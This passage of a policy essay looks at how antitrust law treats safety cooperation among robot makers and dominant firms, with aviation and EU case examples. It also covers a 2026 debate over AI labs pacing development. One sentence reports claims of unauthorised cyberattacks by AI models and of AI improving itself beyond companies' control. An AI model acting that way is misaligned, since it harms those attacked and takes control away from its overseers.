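O'Keefe suggests that a professional body might get around the problem by writing the rule into its code of ethics. Courts have sometimes treated professional codes more leniently if they don't directly affect prices or output and they correct a market failure, such as clients knowing much less than professionals. Engineers already have rules like this. In one case, the same society's ethics board decided that an engineer could not remove emergency exit lights from a building's plans when a supervisor wanted to save money. A similar code could forbid robotics engineers from approving a humanoid that had not passed a falling test.

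But O'Keefe points out that the benefits must go to the customers. A rule protecting a warehouse's own workers might qualify, since the warehouse buys the robots and may know little about them. A rule protecting people on the pavement outside would be harder to defend, because they aren't buying anything. This is a strange result, since the people robots injure will often be bystanders.

Other kinds of cooperation carry much less risk. Competitors can usually develop test methods together, and they can share records of injuries and near misses if they leave out prices and production plans. They can also write safety standards if they do it fairly. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, packed a fire safety association's meeting with recruits to vote against plastic conduit. Plastic lost by four votes, and a plastic conduit maker later sued and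 won. The Supreme Court said in that case that private safety standards can help competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure prevents bias from members who would gain by stifling competition. Company A could give its rivals the contact-detecting stop with little legal risk, because the rivals would probably sell more robots as a result.

Governments can also permit cooperation that competition law might otherwise forbid. Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies need not wait for one. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, proposes an industry group modelled on section 708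 of the Defense Production Act, which protects companies from competition law when they cooperate under a government-approved plan. The US government used section 708 in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Officials supervise the companies, which makes it harder for them to fix prices secretly.

### Not competing on safety

Airlines often say they don't compete on safety. Robot makers could adopt the same idea and treat safety as something every company has to match, not as a selling point.

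Aviation has practical arrangements for cooperating on safety. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs. NASA removes their names before it shares the reports, and it has no power to punish anyone. In the late 1990s American airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators also formed a group to study accidents and agree on fixes. The US aviation regulator says the group's work, along with new aircraft and rules, cut the risk of dying on a commercial flight by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

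Robot makers could copy the reporting system fairly easily. A university or an insurer-funded body like IIHS could collect reports of near misses from every maker and publish the patterns without naming companies. If one maker found that its humanoid tended to mistake a crouching person for a box, the others could test for the same error within weeks.

The rest of the aviation model may be harder to copy. Aviation had a strong regulator and independent crash investigators before its companies began cooperating this closely. A plane crash also frightens passengers away from other airlines, so every airline gains when its rivals are safe. Waymo's experience after Cruise's crash suggests that robot companies do not always share losses like this.

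Aviation's record is not perfect either. The Boeing 737 MAX had a warning for when two sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Neither of the planes that crashed had that display. Boeing had not intended to sell the warning as an extra, but it knew about the problem for more than a year before the first crash and didn't tell the airlines.

Companies that agree to match one another on safety may also agree not to do any better. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting the others. All three could clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, but they had agreed not to compete by doing so. If robot makers promised not to advertise their injury rates, Company A would have much less reason to lower its rate from 4 to 3. Robot makers should therefore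 agree on a minimum and share what they learn about accidents, but stay free to do better and to tell customers about it.

### What the law expects of a dominant company

Dominance alone is legal in the United States and the European Union. In the US, a company can legally gain or keep a monopoly by selling a better product, but not by improper means. In the EU, a dominant company breaks the law if it abuses its position, which can include charging unfairly high prices. A lawful monopolist in the US is generally free to charge such prices.

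The two systems also have different thresholds for dominance. EU courts normally presume that a company with at least half of a market dominates it. In a famous 1945 opinion, a US court doubted that 60 or 64% would be enough for a monopoly. Company A, with 60% of the robots, would therefore probably count as dominant in Europe but perhaps not in America.

In a 1983 case about Michelin's tyres, the EU's highest court held that a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct damage genuine competition. This legal duty is narrower than a duty to limit one's own dominance. A dominant robot maker can still sell as many robots as customers want if it wins those customers by making safer robots. It can't pay warehouses to buy only its robots, though a company without a dominant position often could, and it can't sell below cost to drive out a smaller maker.

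EU judges have also considered a dominant company that excluded rivals in the name of safety. Hilti, the leading maker of nail guns for building sites, tied sales of its cartridges to sales of its nails, and argued that other companies' nails were dangerous in its guns. In 1991 an EU court ruled that a dominant company should not act on its own to remove products it considers dangerous, whether or not it is right about them. Britain had officials to enforce its safety laws, and Hilti had never complained to them. By the same reasoning, a robot company that thinks a rival's battery or gripper is unsafe should take its evidence to a regulator. Hospitals would probably have been better off if Intuitive had done that with its concerns about reset instruments.

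Selling less can also break the law. The drug company AstraZeneca withdrew its licences for capsules of its ulcer drug Losec in some countries, where makers of cheaper copies needed those licences to get their products approved quickly. The EU's highest court upheld the finding of abuse in 2012. If A withdrew an older robot that rivals' parts and software depended on, and said it was being cautious, a European regulator would examine who benefited.

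### The 2026 argument over slowing AI

AI developers have argued for much of 2026 about whether companies or governments should slow them down. In June, according to Felstead, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed an open letter stating that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Dean Ball, one of the signers, wanted only a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's.

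On September 12 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He worried that AI might soon improve itself faster than companies could control it, and cited unauthorised cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports that Altman agreed and promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, while Musk wrote, "Dario is right." NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) also lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters, though the supporters did not all want the same thing.

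Smaller companies objected immediately. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute in the United Arab Emirates whose model is about six months behind the best, told NPR that after an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a private slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the companies with the most computing power and money. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, warned that locked-out rivals would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

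Bellamy and Frosst compete with the leaders, so they have as much to gain from their argument as Amodei has from the opposite one. But economists have long made the general point. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also complains that METR, an evaluator Amodei favours, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. That doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong, but a company should not choose the outsiders who check its restraint.

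Executives may also lobby against the rules they praise. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes New York legislator Alex Bores, who says that technology companies have long done this and points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Lobbying records are a useful check on a company's sincerity because they show what it does when a limit is close to being imposed.

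The objection that a slowdown protects the leaders is strong against a private agreement or a freeze on everyone. It is weaker against the law that Amodei proposed in November, which would cover only the most advanced companies. Under such a law, Bellamy's institute would not have to slow down until its own models were as capable as the leaders', so it could catch up.

Amodei conceded in that essay that self-regulation was not enough, because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public. Compliance should be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. The investor David Sacks compared Amodei's ideas to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Boeing is a warning, though, that regulated industries can thrive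 and still have few companies in them.

Some people think a leader should stop without waiting for a law. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that the danger is now so great that stopping alone is rational, and that one company's stopping makes it easier for others. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he thinks the danger is high enough for a leader to slow down even if its rival doesn't. thezvi did not yet agree with Irving, but within two weeks had become less confident in disagreeing.

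### What carries over to robots

Slowing down suits hazardous technology much better than protective technology, so the case for slowing AI carries over mainly to strong general-purpose humanoids.

Governments can enforce some limits on robots more easily than limits on AI training. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests left out underground explosions because other countries could not reliably detect them, and that a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Inspectors can count the humanoids in a care home and test one by dropping it onto a crash-test dummy, but they can't count the copies a hostile buyer has made of a control model.

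The criticism that rules protect market leaders applies to robots too. Suppose a safety permit for a new humanoid costs $30 million in tests and paperwork. Company A, with 600,000 robots, would pay $50 per robot. A start-up with 3,000 robots would pay $10,000 per robot, which might keep it out of the market. If the start-up's robots were as dangerous as those of A's other rivals, replacing them with A's would prevent about five serious injuries a year. That is a small gain if the start-up might have become the safe competitor that the market lacks.

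One remedy is to exempt small companies. An article on Lawfare describes AI rules that apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though start-ups doubt that this spares them. Such an exemption makes some sense for AI, where the most dangerous models are expensive to build, but little sense for robots, because a heavy humanoid can crush a patient whether its maker is large or small. Rules for robots should instead depend on the machine's weight, strength and speed, and on who will be near it, so a small delivery cart might need almost no paperwork.

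Permits could also come in stages, as they do for driverless cars in California, where a company needs separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to deploy. After a basic falling test, a start-up could put its first 50 humanoids into care homes with staff watching them, and pay for the full set of tests only when it wanted to sell thousands. The public would pay for some of this supervision but would get more competitors in return. Permits also let a state punish one company, as California did with Cruise, without stopping the others.

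Limiting the number of robots would be a much worse idea. New York has capped its yellow cabs since 1937, and by 2014 the right to run one sold for more than $1 million. The cap made existing owners rich and did nothing to make drivers more careful. A city that capped robotaxis at today's number would give Waymo a similar advantage, even if the council meant to restrain it. Keeping the market open to new companies, as Smith and Wansley prefer, is safer.

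If a government wants to limit dominance itself, American banking law has a better model. A bank generally may not buy another if the purchase would leave it with more than 10% of the country's deposits, but it may go past 10% by attracting customers. A similar rule for robots would let Company A reach 90% of the market by selling safer machines, but would stop it from buying the one rival that was about to build even safer ones.
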